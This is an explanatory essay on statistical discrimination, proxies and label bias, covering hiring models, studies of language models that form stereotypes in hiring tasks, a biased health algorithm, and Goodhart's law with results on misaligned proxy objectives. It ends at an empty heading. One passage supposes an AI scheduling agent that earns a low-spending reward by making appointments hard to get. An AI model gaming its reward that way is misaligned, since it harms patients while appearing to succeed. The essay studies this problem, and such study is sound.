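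But no single employer can bring this about. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's policy hardly changes their prospects. If one employer alone lowered its threshold for group B to 0.4, it would lose 0.12 per worker instead of gaining 0.04, and group B would train no more than before. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or the government would have to intervene.

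Employers may also misread why group B is less often qualified. Their experience confirms the pattern every year, but Coate and Loury note that an employer or outside observer who attributes it to inherent limitations of the group would be mistaken. Group membership is informative only because employers expect it to be. Even employers who understood the whole mechanism could not profitably escape it on their own, so the model doesn't depend on this mistake.

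Group A's indifference to discrimination against group B is less realistic. Moro and Norman (2004) changed the model so that production needs both skilled and unskilled labor, and wages depend on the supply of each. When more of group A trains, skilled labor becomes more plentiful and the extra value of a skilled worker falls. Employers then raise the threshold for group B, whose members have less reason to train. The groups end up specializing, and group B cannot reach a better equilibrium unless group A moves to a worse one. In this version, the dominant group always gains from discrimination, which would explain why it might resist attempts to end the discrimination.

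*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* tests part of the mechanism at 34 outlets of a French grocery chain. New cashiers worked with different managers on different days, and the assignment was close to random. Cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names performed worse on days when their manager was biased against minorities. This is good evidence that treatment affects performance. But it concerns effort at work under biased managers, so it is little evidence of whether correct beliefs discourage people from acquiring skills beforehand.

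### When every employer uses the same proxy

The worker from group B with a true productivity of 105 had a 31% chance of being hired by one firm. What if this worker applies to ten firms that all use the same proxy?

If each firm runs its own independent test, the chance that all ten refuse the worker from group B is about 2.5%, compared with only about 1 in 130,000 for the equally productive worker from group A. But if the ten firms all buy the same test score from the same supplier, they all make the same decision, so the chance that all ten refuse is 69% for the worker from B and 31% for the worker from A. No firm has become less accurate, but the firms now make their mistakes about the same people.

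Shared AI models could have this effect. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested this on ten language models from different companies. They gave each model 760 pairs of invented job candidates across 76 occupations and asked which candidate in each pair to call for an interview. They then varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age, and repeated each choice 20 times. A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

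The test compared each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version that had been through post-training, the later stage that turns it into a usable assistant. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Ten models that chose at random would exclude about 1% of candidates, and ten that agreed completely would exclude about half, because one candidate in each pair loses.

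Most of the increase came from agreement on merit. Measures of how well a candidate's skills, degree and job titles matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% after. Bone and colleagues also separated the agreement due to similar demographic biases from the rest. The average correlation between pairs of models rose by 0.09 for the biases and by 0.38 for the rest. Because the models became better at judging candidates, they rejected the same candidates more often.

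The burden differed mainly by age. Post-trained models were 3.6 percentage points less likely than base models to call back older candidates, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. After post-training, exclusion rates averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. For one family of models, the researchers traced the age bias to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. This step also brought the largest improvement in judging candidates' qualifications.

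Earlier discrimination varied more from firm to firm. Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which American employers called back Black applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than white ones, with wide differences between firms. An applicant rejected by one firm might be treated better by the next.

The study is limited evidence that accurate proxies cause harm. The candidates had short lists of traits instead of full résumés, and each faced only one rival. The study also had no measure of how well anyone would do the job, so the age penalty could reflect accurate beliefs, false beliefs or something closer to a taste.

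### Is statistical discrimination efficient?

Employers in these models do the best they can for themselves. Whether this is also best for society depends on the model.

In Phelps's basic model, discrimination only redistributes income. Everyone works at the same job, and each worker's output doesn't depend on what the employer believes, so Fang and Moro find that total output would not change if employers had to ignore group membership.

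Once employers must decide who does what, the proxy helps them put people in the right jobs. If the firm with a hiring bar of 100 and equally large groups could not use group membership, its best policy would be a single score threshold of about 104. The two workers with a true productivity of 105 would then each have about a 54% chance of being hired. But the firm's average gain per applicant, counted as productivity above 100, would fall from 1.54 to 1.41 points. The unequal treatment therefore raises output here, but it does so by reducing the chances that able members of group B are hired.

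Training can reverse this conclusion. In the Lundberg and Startz example, the last unit of training adds 10 points in both groups but costs workers in group A twice as much as workers in group B. Moving some training from A to B would therefore cut costs without reducing output. Fang and Moro conclude that banning the use of group membership generally increases efficiency in this model, but they add that Lundberg and Startz did not consider the result robust.

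In the example, an employer who had to fit one straight line to both groups would give scores a weight of one third, less than the average of 0.5 and 0.25. The two groups would receive equal training, but less in total. The average gain from training, after costs, would fall from 5.9 points to 5.6, compared with 10 under a perfect test.

Schwab's 1986 model, which Fang and Moro also describe, doesn't give a clear answer either. Workers can join a standardized labor market, where nobody can observe individual productivity and everyone earns the average, or work for themselves and earn according to their ability. The ablest workers in the standardized market produce more than they earn there, so too few able people join. If employers can tell two groups apart, the more productive group earns a higher standardized wage. Banning this distinction would equalize the wages, which would draw in more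 of the less productive group but drive out some of the more productive one. The total effect depends on how ability is distributed in each group.

Coate and Loury make the clearest case against discrimination. In their model, both employers and workers do better when more of a group becomes qualified, so an equilibrium with negative stereotypes leaves both worse off than they could be. Fang and Moro caution that efficiency is hard to judge fully in this model because wages are set outside it.

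The strongest case on the other side comes from Norman's 2004 analysis of a planner who assigns people to tasks. In one example, production needs equal numbers of people on a complex task and a simple one, and only the complex task requires training. Training is free for half the workers in each group and costs 0.1 for the rest. A planner who must treat the groups alike does best by training everyone, which yields an output of 0.5 at a cost of 0.05 per person. If the planner can treat the groups differently, it is better to train only group A and put all of group B on the simple task. Output is still 0.5, but the cost halves, and the planner can share the savings so that group B is better off too.

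This result is correct, but it justifies very little. The planner needs a visible way to tell half the workers not to train, and a public lottery would work as well as race. The planner also chooses to compensate group B, which need not happen in a market. Finally, the gain depends on production needing both tasks. When output is just the sum of what the two tasks contribute, Norman's planner can sustain the unequal arrangement only by transferring resources from the disadvantaged group to the favored one.

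### Does the theory encourage stereotyping?

Economics textbooks and lectures often present statistical discrimination as rational and profit-maximizing. The sociologist András Tilcsik argued in 2021 that this presentation can lead people to see stereotyping as acceptable. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's research brief *How we talk about discrimination affects discriminatory behaviours* describes the experiment behind his argument. About 2,500 Americans with managerial experience each read one of four texts: an account of statistical discrimination, the same account with critical commentary, an account of taste-based discrimination, or an unrelated text. They then hired four of ten candidates in a simulation.

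People in the control groups chose equal numbers of men and women on average. Those who had read about statistical discrimination without the commentary chose teams that were 55% men and 45% women, or about one fewer woman for every five teams. They also rated stereotypes as more accurate and stereotyping as more acceptable. The critical commentary reduced these effects. Participants chose in a survey shortly after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or how large it would be in real hiring.

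Onuchic replies to Tilcsik that only some economic models present discrimination as an unfortunate but efficient outcome. Arrow's model describes a coordination failure, in which everyone could do better, and many newer models describe employers who learn too little about a group. Onuchic adds that even Phelps's theory specifies almost nothing about which traits should define the groups. I find this reply convincing as a defense of the theory, but it answers Tilcsik less well, because the participants in Tilcsik's study read the version of the theory that textbooks usually present.

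### Which harms need people who respond?

Unequal errors and shared refusals follow from how the optimizer combines its evidence and don't depend on anyone's response, so they can arise in any trained system that uses a proxy as evidence. An agent that treats redness as a sign of a door will misjudge blue doors more often than red ones, and copies of that agent will all misjudge the same doors. Whether this harms anyone depends on what the system is for.

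The loss of skills and the self-fulfilling beliefs occur only when people can respond to how they are judged. They must have some idea of how the system will judge them and be able to change what it predicts. Applicants, borrowers and students can often do this, but doors can't, and the rowers in the DeepMind experiment couldn't either, because the researchers fixed who rowed well. These two harms therefore carry over to AI systems that judge people or other agents that learn, and there is no reason to expect them elsewhere.

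Where people do respond, testing a model's accuracy will not reveal the problem. A model trained on records from the Coate and Loury example would learn that 60% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, and this would remain true of new applicants as long as employers kept using the same thresholds. The records would not show that the groups had started out identical.

Each of Coate and Loury's employers was too small to change what workers expect, but a developer whose model screens applicants for most employers is large enough to do so. If the developer set a threshold of 0.4 for both groups, and workers knew and believed this, 60% of group B would become qualified and the new threshold would be the profitable one. Until workers responded, employers would lose 0.12 on every group B applicant they screened.

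## Why does experience not always correct a bad proxy?

An employer that is wrong about a group should be able to find out, because it sees how well its hires do the job. The earlier employer believes that group B averages 90 when it averages 100, and so underestimates the group's applicants by 5 points. The group B workers it hires will beat its predictions by 5 points on average. Any one of them may do better or worse by luck, but over 25 hires most of this luck cancels out, and the employer would almost certainly notice the pattern.

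This hopeful argument works because the mistake is small. A bigger mistake leads the employer to hire fewer group B applicants, so it collects less evidence against its belief. With the small mistake, an employer that hires anyone it estimates at 100 or more still hires the 24% of group B applicants who score at least 110. If it believed that the group averaged 60, it would require a score of 140 and hire only about 1 in 430.

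### Learning only from your own choices

Statisticians study this situation as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payoffs and learns about a machine only by playing it. The gambler can exploit the machine with the best record so far, or explore the others, which may cost money now but pay off later.

Suppose a firm can always hire from group A, whose workers it knows to average 100. Group B's workers average 103, with a standard deviation of 10, but the firm doesn't know this. It hires from B as long as the B workers it has hired so far average at least 100. The first B worker has a 38% chance of falling short, in which case the firm never hires from B again. Over an unlimited number of hires, the firm has about a 64% chance of giving up on the better group.

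The opposite mistake, overestimating a group, doesn't last. If group B really averaged 97, its record would eventually fall below 100, and the firm would discover its error and stop hiring from the group. But a firm that underestimates a group stops hiring from it and so gets no more evidence about it. A false belief that survives for this reason is a learning trap. It differs from the self-fulfilling beliefs in Coate and Loury's model, which are true.

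Some kinds of machine learning avoid this problem. A model that learns to label images is given the right answer for every training example, including the ones it got wrong. But a lender's model learns only from people who received loans, and an agent that learns from rewards receives them only for what it did. If an agent has learned to walk to red doors and never tries anything else, it won't learn that blue doors lead to reward, even if its designers add them to the training mazes. This is one reason designers often make such agents take some random actions during training.

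### A market that stops hiring from a group

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, show how a whole market can fall into a learning trap even though no firm is prejudiced and the groups are identical. In their model, many firms hire one worker each, one after another. Every applicant has visible characteristics, such as exam scores or recommendation letters, and all firms can see how earlier hires turned out. The firms use this shared record to estimate how the characteristics relate to skill, separately for each group. With a single characteristic x, the skill of worker i from group g, and the firms' estimate of the group's coefficient θ, are

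$$y_i=\theta_g x_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \hat\theta_g=\frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\lambda+\sum x_i^2}$$

The sums run over the group's past hires, ε is unpredictable variation, and λ is a constant that steadies the estimate when there are few data. The true θ is the same for both groups, but the firms don't know that. They have reason to estimate it separately for each group, because the same evidence can mean different things. For example, Komiyama and Noda cite a study that found that recommendation letters for women applying to medical faculties differed systematically from letters for men.

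After a few initial hires from each group, every firm picks the applicant with the highest predicted skill. If the first minority hires happen to do badly, firms underestimate the skill of minority applicants. No firm wants to hire a minority applicant just to test the estimate, since it would bear the risk and only later firms would benefit.

Whether the error lasts depends largely on how many majority applicants there are. Suppose the true θ is 1, and firms estimate it correctly for the majority but as 0.5 for the minority. Let x have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, as in Komiyama and Noda's simulations. With one applicant from each group, the minority applicant looks better for about a quarter of the jobs, because the majority applicant is sometimes weak. These hires will soon correct the estimate. With ten majority applicants and one minority applicant, at least one of the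 ten is nearly always good, and the minority applicant looks best for only about 1 job in 1,400. There is almost an even chance that a thousand firms in a row hire nobody from the minority, even though the minority applicant would have been the best choice for about 90 of them.

Komiyama and Noda prove general versions of both results. They measure the loss from each hire as the gap in predictable skill between the best applicant and the one the firm chose. With one applicant from each group, the expected total loss over N hires grows at most roughly in proportion to √N. A hundred times as many hires therefore bring at most about ten times the loss, and the average loss per hire shrinks. But if there is one minority applicant and more than log₂N majority applicants (about 10 for a thousand hires and 20 for a million), the market may never again hire from the minority, which they call perpetual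 underestimation. The probability of this falls so slowly as N grows that the expected loss rises almost in proportion to N.

They also simulated 4,000 markets with 1,000 hires each and two minority applicants for every job. Perpetual underestimation was rare with two majority applicants per job and became more frequent as they raised that number to 10, 30 and 100.

Firms that ignored group membership would avoid this trap, because they would apply what they had learned from majority workers to everyone. That would work well here only because the groups are identical. If letters or exam scores meant different things for the two groups, ignoring group membership would introduce other errors.

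### Komiyama and Noda's remedies

One remedy is to pay firms to experiment. The subsidy for hiring an applicant is the difference between the highest plausible estimate of the applicant's skill, given the data, and the ordinary estimate. It is large for groups with few past hires and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Under this rule the total loss grows only like √N, but the total subsidy also keeps growing at that rate because the uncertainty never quite disappears.

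A hybrid rule stops the subsidy once the uncertainty falls below a threshold. By then the estimate for the minority is good enough that ordinary variation among applicants will correct the remaining error. The total loss is of the same order as before, while the total subsidy hardly grows with N. In the simulations, firms also lost less skill under the hybrid rule than under the permanent subsidy, probably because the permanent subsidy led them to hire from the minority more often than necessary.

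Komiyama and Noda's other remedy is the Rooney Rule, a policy from American football that requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In their version, a firm interviews two finalists and learns something about each that was not in the application. If interviews are informative enough, minority finalists are sometimes hired despite the low estimate of their skill, and firms learn from hiring them. However, when there are many majority applicants, the second-best of them is often better than the best minority applicant, and the rule prevents the firm from interviewing that person. The resulting loss of skill continues even after firms' estimates have become accurate. In the simulations, a permanent Rooney Rule led to a greater loss of skill than no intervention. Dropping the rule after 100 hires reduced the loss and still made hiring fairer.

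Komiyama and Noda conclude that affirmative action works against this kind of discrimination but should be temporary. Coate and Loury were more pessimistic about quotas, partly because the workers in their model choose whether to become qualified. In Komiyama and Noda's model, skill is fixed. They expect that if workers could improve their skills, underestimation would also discourage minority workers from doing so, and the losses would be larger.

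### Learning from good news and from bad news

A bad start matters more in some jobs than in others. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) in which a firm can give a task to at most one of two workers at a time. The firm doesn't know how skilled they are, but it considers worker A slightly more promising than worker B, so it gives A the task first.

In some jobs, employers learn mainly from breakthroughs, such as a scientist's discovery. Suppose only good workers have breakthroughs, about once a year, and the firm thinks A is 51% likely to be good and B 50%, so it tries A first. After t years without a breakthrough, the odds that A is good fall from 1.04 to 1.04e⁻ᵗ. They reach B's odds of 1 after about two weeks, and the firm then treats the two workers alike. A had only a 2% chance of a breakthrough before B got a turn. Onuchic calls such early discrimination self-correcting.

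In other jobs, employers learn mainly from disasters. Suppose only bad pilots have serious accidents. Each uneventful day then raises the firm's opinion of A, who keeps the job until there is an accident. If A is good, there will never be one, so there is a 51% chance that B never gets to fly. Making the workers more similar initially barely helps, because if A has a 50.1% chance of being good, B still has a 50.1% chance of never flying. Onuchic calls this spiralling, because the ratio of the workers' expected payoffs does not approach 1 even as the initial gap approaches zero.

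The firm may be right that B is 50% likely to be good, but it has no occasion to learn more about B.

### A hiring game with invented groups

People can form false stereotypes from this kind of experience. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) demonstrates this in two online experiments with 2,404 participants, whose early luck led them to see differences between groups that did not differ. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a later version of the task.

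The player is a hiring consultant in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills one vacancy by choosing among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player knows nothing about the applicants except their group. After each choice, the player learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 0.9 chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

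The 20 jobs fall into four classes, depending on whether people associate them with warmth and with competence. Doctors are high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers are high only on competence and childcare aides only on warmth. The stratification index measures how far the player funnels each group into particular classes. If p_j is the share of a group's hires that are in class j, the index is

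$$\text{SI}=2-\text{average of } H,\qquad H=-\sum_{j=1}^{4}p_j\log_2 p_j$$

where the average is over groups and repeated games. H is 2 for a group that is spread evenly over the four classes and 0 for a group that works in only one, so the index runs from 0 (no segregation) to 2 (complete segregation). If a group's ten hires split 7, 1, 1 and 1, its score is 0.64. A split of 9 and 1 gives 1.53. Even random assignment scores 0.25, because so few hires rarely divide evenly.

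Each model played 30 games with each type of prompt. "Frontier" here means the newest model that the researchers tested from each family.

| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

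Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than older and smaller ones in the same family. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 had a segregation score more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku's. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test for social bias in single answers, did worse in this game. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes and so more quickly favor a group that has already succeeded in similar jobs.

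These figures come from the study's first version, and the newest models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the researchers also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but it doesn't give their individual scores. It reports that the models segregated 65% more than people did, which matches the first version's average.

The models formed these stereotypes during the game. Which group ended up in which jobs varied from game to game about as much as it did with human players. When Wu and colleagues offered the models single vacancies with no history, the models' combined choices were less segregated than random assignment in a 40-round game. The researchers also ran the game with real ethnic groups and jobs stereotypically associated with them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again segregated heavily, but this time they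 gave each group similar jobs in every game, which suggests they relied on associations from their training.

### What reduced the segregation

Wu and colleagues first changed how the models produced their answers. Asking them to reason step by step usually lowered the index a little, though often not statistically significantly. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's outputs more random, had no significant effect on three of the four models. The index for the fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, fell to 0.91, which was still higher than the index for people.

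Changing the story around the game made little difference. With no points at stake, the average index was 1.13 when the models placed refugees in Canadian cities and 1.26 when they placed conscripts in military camps.

Lowering everyone's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1 helped more, especially when combined with step-by-step reasoning. Llama 4 Maverick's index was 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici's model suggests a possible reason. At a success rate of 0.9, failure is rare, so a group that starts well in a job tends to keep it. At 0.1, most first choices fail, which gives the player reason to try another group. But with more realistic rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o's index rose back to 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

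In the refugee version, telling the models each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, and telling them hair color and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The researchers assigned these traits at random and describe no link between the traits and success, so the models may have started to credit age or education for outcomes that were due to luck. The drop may therefore be different from Phelps's result that employers rely less on the group when they have better direct signals, although the two look similar.

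The researchers tried asking the models to be fair, listing equality and fairness among the models' values, and describing the city as one that values diversity. Each of these sometimes reduced segregation, but far less than a bonus for variety did. The first hire from a group in a class of jobs earned 1 extra point, the second ½, the third ⅓, and so on. With this bonus, all the models except Gemini produced less segregation than both random assignment and people who were offered the same bonus.

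With ten vacancies in each class, a player who spreads the groups evenly earns about 27 bonus points, roughly 15 more than a player who always hires the same group for the same class. That is a large difference in a game where successful hires bring in about 36 points. The models' response to the bonus shows that they could follow a changed objective, but it is weak evidence about whether they had stopped believing in differences between the groups. In another version of the game, where each group really was suited to different jobs, the same bonus made the models' hires less successful.

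### Does repeating a choice cost anything?

A player of the original game can expect 36 successes in 40 rounds whatever they do, whether they explore or always hire Tufas as doctors. It is therefore hard to call the models' choices irrational.

They were also a reasonable response to what the models knew. Suppose a player initially thinks that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, separately for each group and class of jobs. After one successful Tufa doctor, the player should expect the next one to succeed with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a group they have not tried. Hiring another Tufa is therefore the best choice for that round. The instructions also encourage this kind of inference, since they state that jobs may require different skills and give no information about applicants except their group.

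Wu and colleagues partly answer this objection. In one experiment, they gave each group a 0.9 chance of success in its best class of jobs, and 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75 in the others. Over 40 rounds, a player who knew the best group for every job could expect 36 successes, compared with 33 from choosing at random. After the 40 rounds, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at various jobs. The models were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and they named the worst group 23.3% of the time. Doubling the game to 80 rounds did not help.

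This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems, because the differences are very hard to detect. A player who tried every group equally often in every class, and then named the one with the best record, would be right only about a third of the time after 40 rounds and 39% of the time after 80. The models did worse and, unlike this player, did not improve with the extra rounds. They probably did explore too little, but even with ideal exploration they would have been wrong more often than right.

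The objection is correct about the original game, but the result still harms the Wekis who would have done just as well as doctors, and only them. In Komiyama and Noda's market, excluding a group wastes skill, because firms can see differences between individual applicants and still pass over the best one. An outsider could measure that loss and show it to the firms. In the game, a player who hires Wekis only as janitors scores as well as one who treats everyone alike, so there is no lost score to measure and the player has no incentive to stop.

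## What if the measured target is itself a proxy?

An employer that keeps hiring from a group will eventually correct a false belief about it if its records measure what it cares about. So far, the employer has wanted productive workers and recorded each worker's productivity. Real employers often record something easier to measure instead, such as a supervisor's rating. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called its label, and the label may differ from the target.

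Errors in the label do more damage when they are systematic than when they are random. The program in the earlier hiring example learned to add half the test score to 50 and deduct 5 points for group B. If supervisors rate some workers too high and others too low at random, the errors cancel out over many workers and the program learns the same rule. But if supervisors rate everyone in group B 4 points too low, the program learns to deduct 9 points. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls errors in the recorded outcome label bias, and suggests that researchers may have neglected it because they often assume such errors are random. That assumption is wrong in many settings. Arrest records, for example, differ systematically from the offences people commit.

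More data would not expose the 4-point error, because the firm would normally check the program on records held out of training, and supervisors wrote those records too.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They worked with a large academic hospital to obtain the algorithm's scores, along with medical records and insurance claims, for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015.

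The algorithm calculated a risk score from each patient's claims in the previous year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked doctors to consider the program for their patients above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, these patients should have been equally ill on average. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

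The developers trained the algorithm to predict health care costs. Cost seems a reasonable label for need because sicker patients usually cost more, but the health system spent less on Black patients, who had less access to care, than on equally ill White patients. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides by Mullainathan, one of the study's authors, describes the algorithm's cost predictions as well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

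Comparing the groups' average scores and costs would not have revealed the problem. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average (the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for White patients) and slightly higher costs ($8,442 a year against $7,540). But they were also sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Dividing average cost by average number of conditions gives roughly $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients.

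To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated a correction that replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This simulation moved patients without retraining a model. A separate study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), tested the effect of changing the label, using a measure of how differently a learning algorithm handles two groups' data. The difference between Black and White patients was 0.47 when the researchers picked high-risk patients by predicted total cost, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero when they used the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Among low-risk patients, the difference was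 statistically significant with either label.

Even a perfect measure of illness would be a proxy, because the hospital wants to help the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. But a very ill patient who would not benefit from extra appointments would still get a high score.

### Judging by a measure and acting on it

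Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that the same thing can happen in many other fields. An algorithm trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale, and they consider this harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. The health algorithm shows why, since it passed the obvious test of predicting its label accurately for both races.

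Their title adapts that of Steven Kerr's 1975 management article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Predicting A and rewarding A are different mistakes. A hospital doesn't change costs by predicting them. But suppose the hospital puts an AI agent in charge of scheduling and rewards the agent for low spending, because healthier patients cost less. The agent can earn this reward by keeping patients healthy or by making appointments hard to get.

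In statistical discrimination theory, an employer uses an applicant's group to judge them, but it can't make its workforce look better by changing anyone's group. Its reliance on this proxy can change how workers behave, as in Coate and Loury's model, but their group stays the same. By contrast, an agent rewarded for a measure can often change the measure directly.

Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) describes it as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law covers two effects that need different remedies. The first occurs whenever someone chooses the best-looking option from a fixed list, and Phelps's formula predicts it exactly. The second occurs only when an optimizer can change what it is measured on.

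### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a firm is choosing one of ten projects. Their true values have a mean of 100 and a variance of 100, but the firm sees only a score for each, which equals the true value plus random noise that also has a variance of 100. The firm picks the project with the highest score.

On average, the top score out of ten is about 122. A project can score high by being good or by being lucky, and the winner has usually been both. Phelps's employer faces the same problem and handles it the same way, by weighing a test score against a group average. When the target and the noise have equal variance, the weight on the score is 0.5, so the winner's expected true value is about 111, halfway between 122 and the average of 100. Only half of its lead over the average, or over the runner-up, is expected to be real. Decision analysts call this shortfall between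 the winner's score and its true value the optimizer's curse.

The firm has still chosen well, because no other project on the list has a higher expected value. If it compares more projects, the disappointment grows, but so does the value of its choice. The firm can correct for the disappointment by discounting the scores before relying on them. Discounting can change which project it chooses when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 130 with a noise variance of 300 is discounted to 107.5, while a score of 120 with a noise variance of 100 is discounted to 110.

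All this depends on the noise following a bell curve. Suppose a fault in the records gives one project in 1,000 a score of 1,000, whatever its true value.

| Projects compared | Top score without faults | True value of the choice without faults | True value of the choice with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 121.8 | 110.9 | 110.8 |
| 100 | 135.5 | 117.7 | 116.0 |
| 1,000 | 145.8 | 122.9 | 108.4 |
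| 10,000 | 154.5 | 127.2 | 100.0 |

A firm choosing among ten projects will hardly ever meet a faulty record, but a firm choosing among 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it, and so do no better than if it had chosen at random. Considering more projects therefore improves the firm's choice at first and then makes it worse. Phelps's formula does not predict this decline, because it assigns a value of 550 to a score of 1,000.

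Better inference could still solve the firm's problem, since a firm that knew about the fault could ignore every score of 1,000. This becomes much harder when the optimizer can create faults itself, because the relation between score and value then depends on what the optimizer does. Past records, however many there are, come from a time when it behaved differently.

### When the measure leaves something out

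Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an optimizer that changes the world instead of choosing from a list. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot that acts for this person has a proxy objective that includes only J < L of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

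Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound, even though the proxy doesn't penalize these attributes. The proof is that if one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it without lowering the proxy's value and use the freed resources for an attribute that the proxy includes.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers put only those two in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

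| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, increasing the proxy also increases the true value, because the site has too little revenue and engagement, and raising them is worth some loss of diversity. The robot continues past the point where the true value is highest, since nothing in its objective changes there. By the end, the proxy has more than tripled and the true value is lower than at the start.

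Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes, for any proxy that omits an attribute and any method of optimization. The first, compactness, means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute adds less and less value relative to its cost, under a few technical assumptions. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

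They also examine ways to avoid this problem. If the robot could hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain. Or the designers could keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. On the website, these are revenue and engagement at first, then diversity and well-being once revenue and engagement have passed 5. Updating the proxy works if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to react.

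### Are the conditions right?

Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail. In one way it is too weak, because the second theorem implies harm only if a missing attribute can fall far enough, and in practice the attribute's lower bound may prevent that. If the website had started at 1, 1, 5 and 5, with a true value of 12, the same optimization would have raised its true value to 14.1.

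Compactness is also too strong because it rules out any true value with a lower bound, and a proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows that true value can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than others. The proxy then leads to the same bad outcome, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that at least one missing attribute is above its minimum in the best achievable states. Full optimization of the proxy then never reaches the best outcome. Actual Balance is stronger, requiring that some missing attribute is above its minimum today and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Full optimization then makes things worse than doing nothing. Neth's example is an academic department that maximizes its number of publications.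 The department may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all significance.

Neth's conditions allow for a true value that has a floor, but they also come closer to assuming the conclusion. The first theorem shows that missing attributes end up at their minimum, and Actual Balance comes close to assuming that this outcome is worse than the present. The condition has to be checked case by case. In the website example, it holds only if the starting value is above about 17.3, because a site with no diversity can still be worth that much if the other three attributes are equal. From a starting value of 16, the proxy does harm even though the condition fails.

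Whether to use a proxy at all also depends on how it compares with the present. On the website, using the proxy leads to a result 5.9 points below the best outcome. If measuring all four attributes would cost more than those points are worth, the designers should not measure them. In that case, they should use the proxy if the site starts at 12 but leave the site alone if it starts at 16.

These results concern the long run. They don't establish how soon the damage comes, and an optimizer that stops early may do only good. But stopping in time requires knowing when true value has begun to fall, and Neth points out that the effects may be delayed or have other causes. Updating the proxy is no easier, because the designers would need to measure attributes they left out partly because they couldn't measure them.

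### A correlation that breaks

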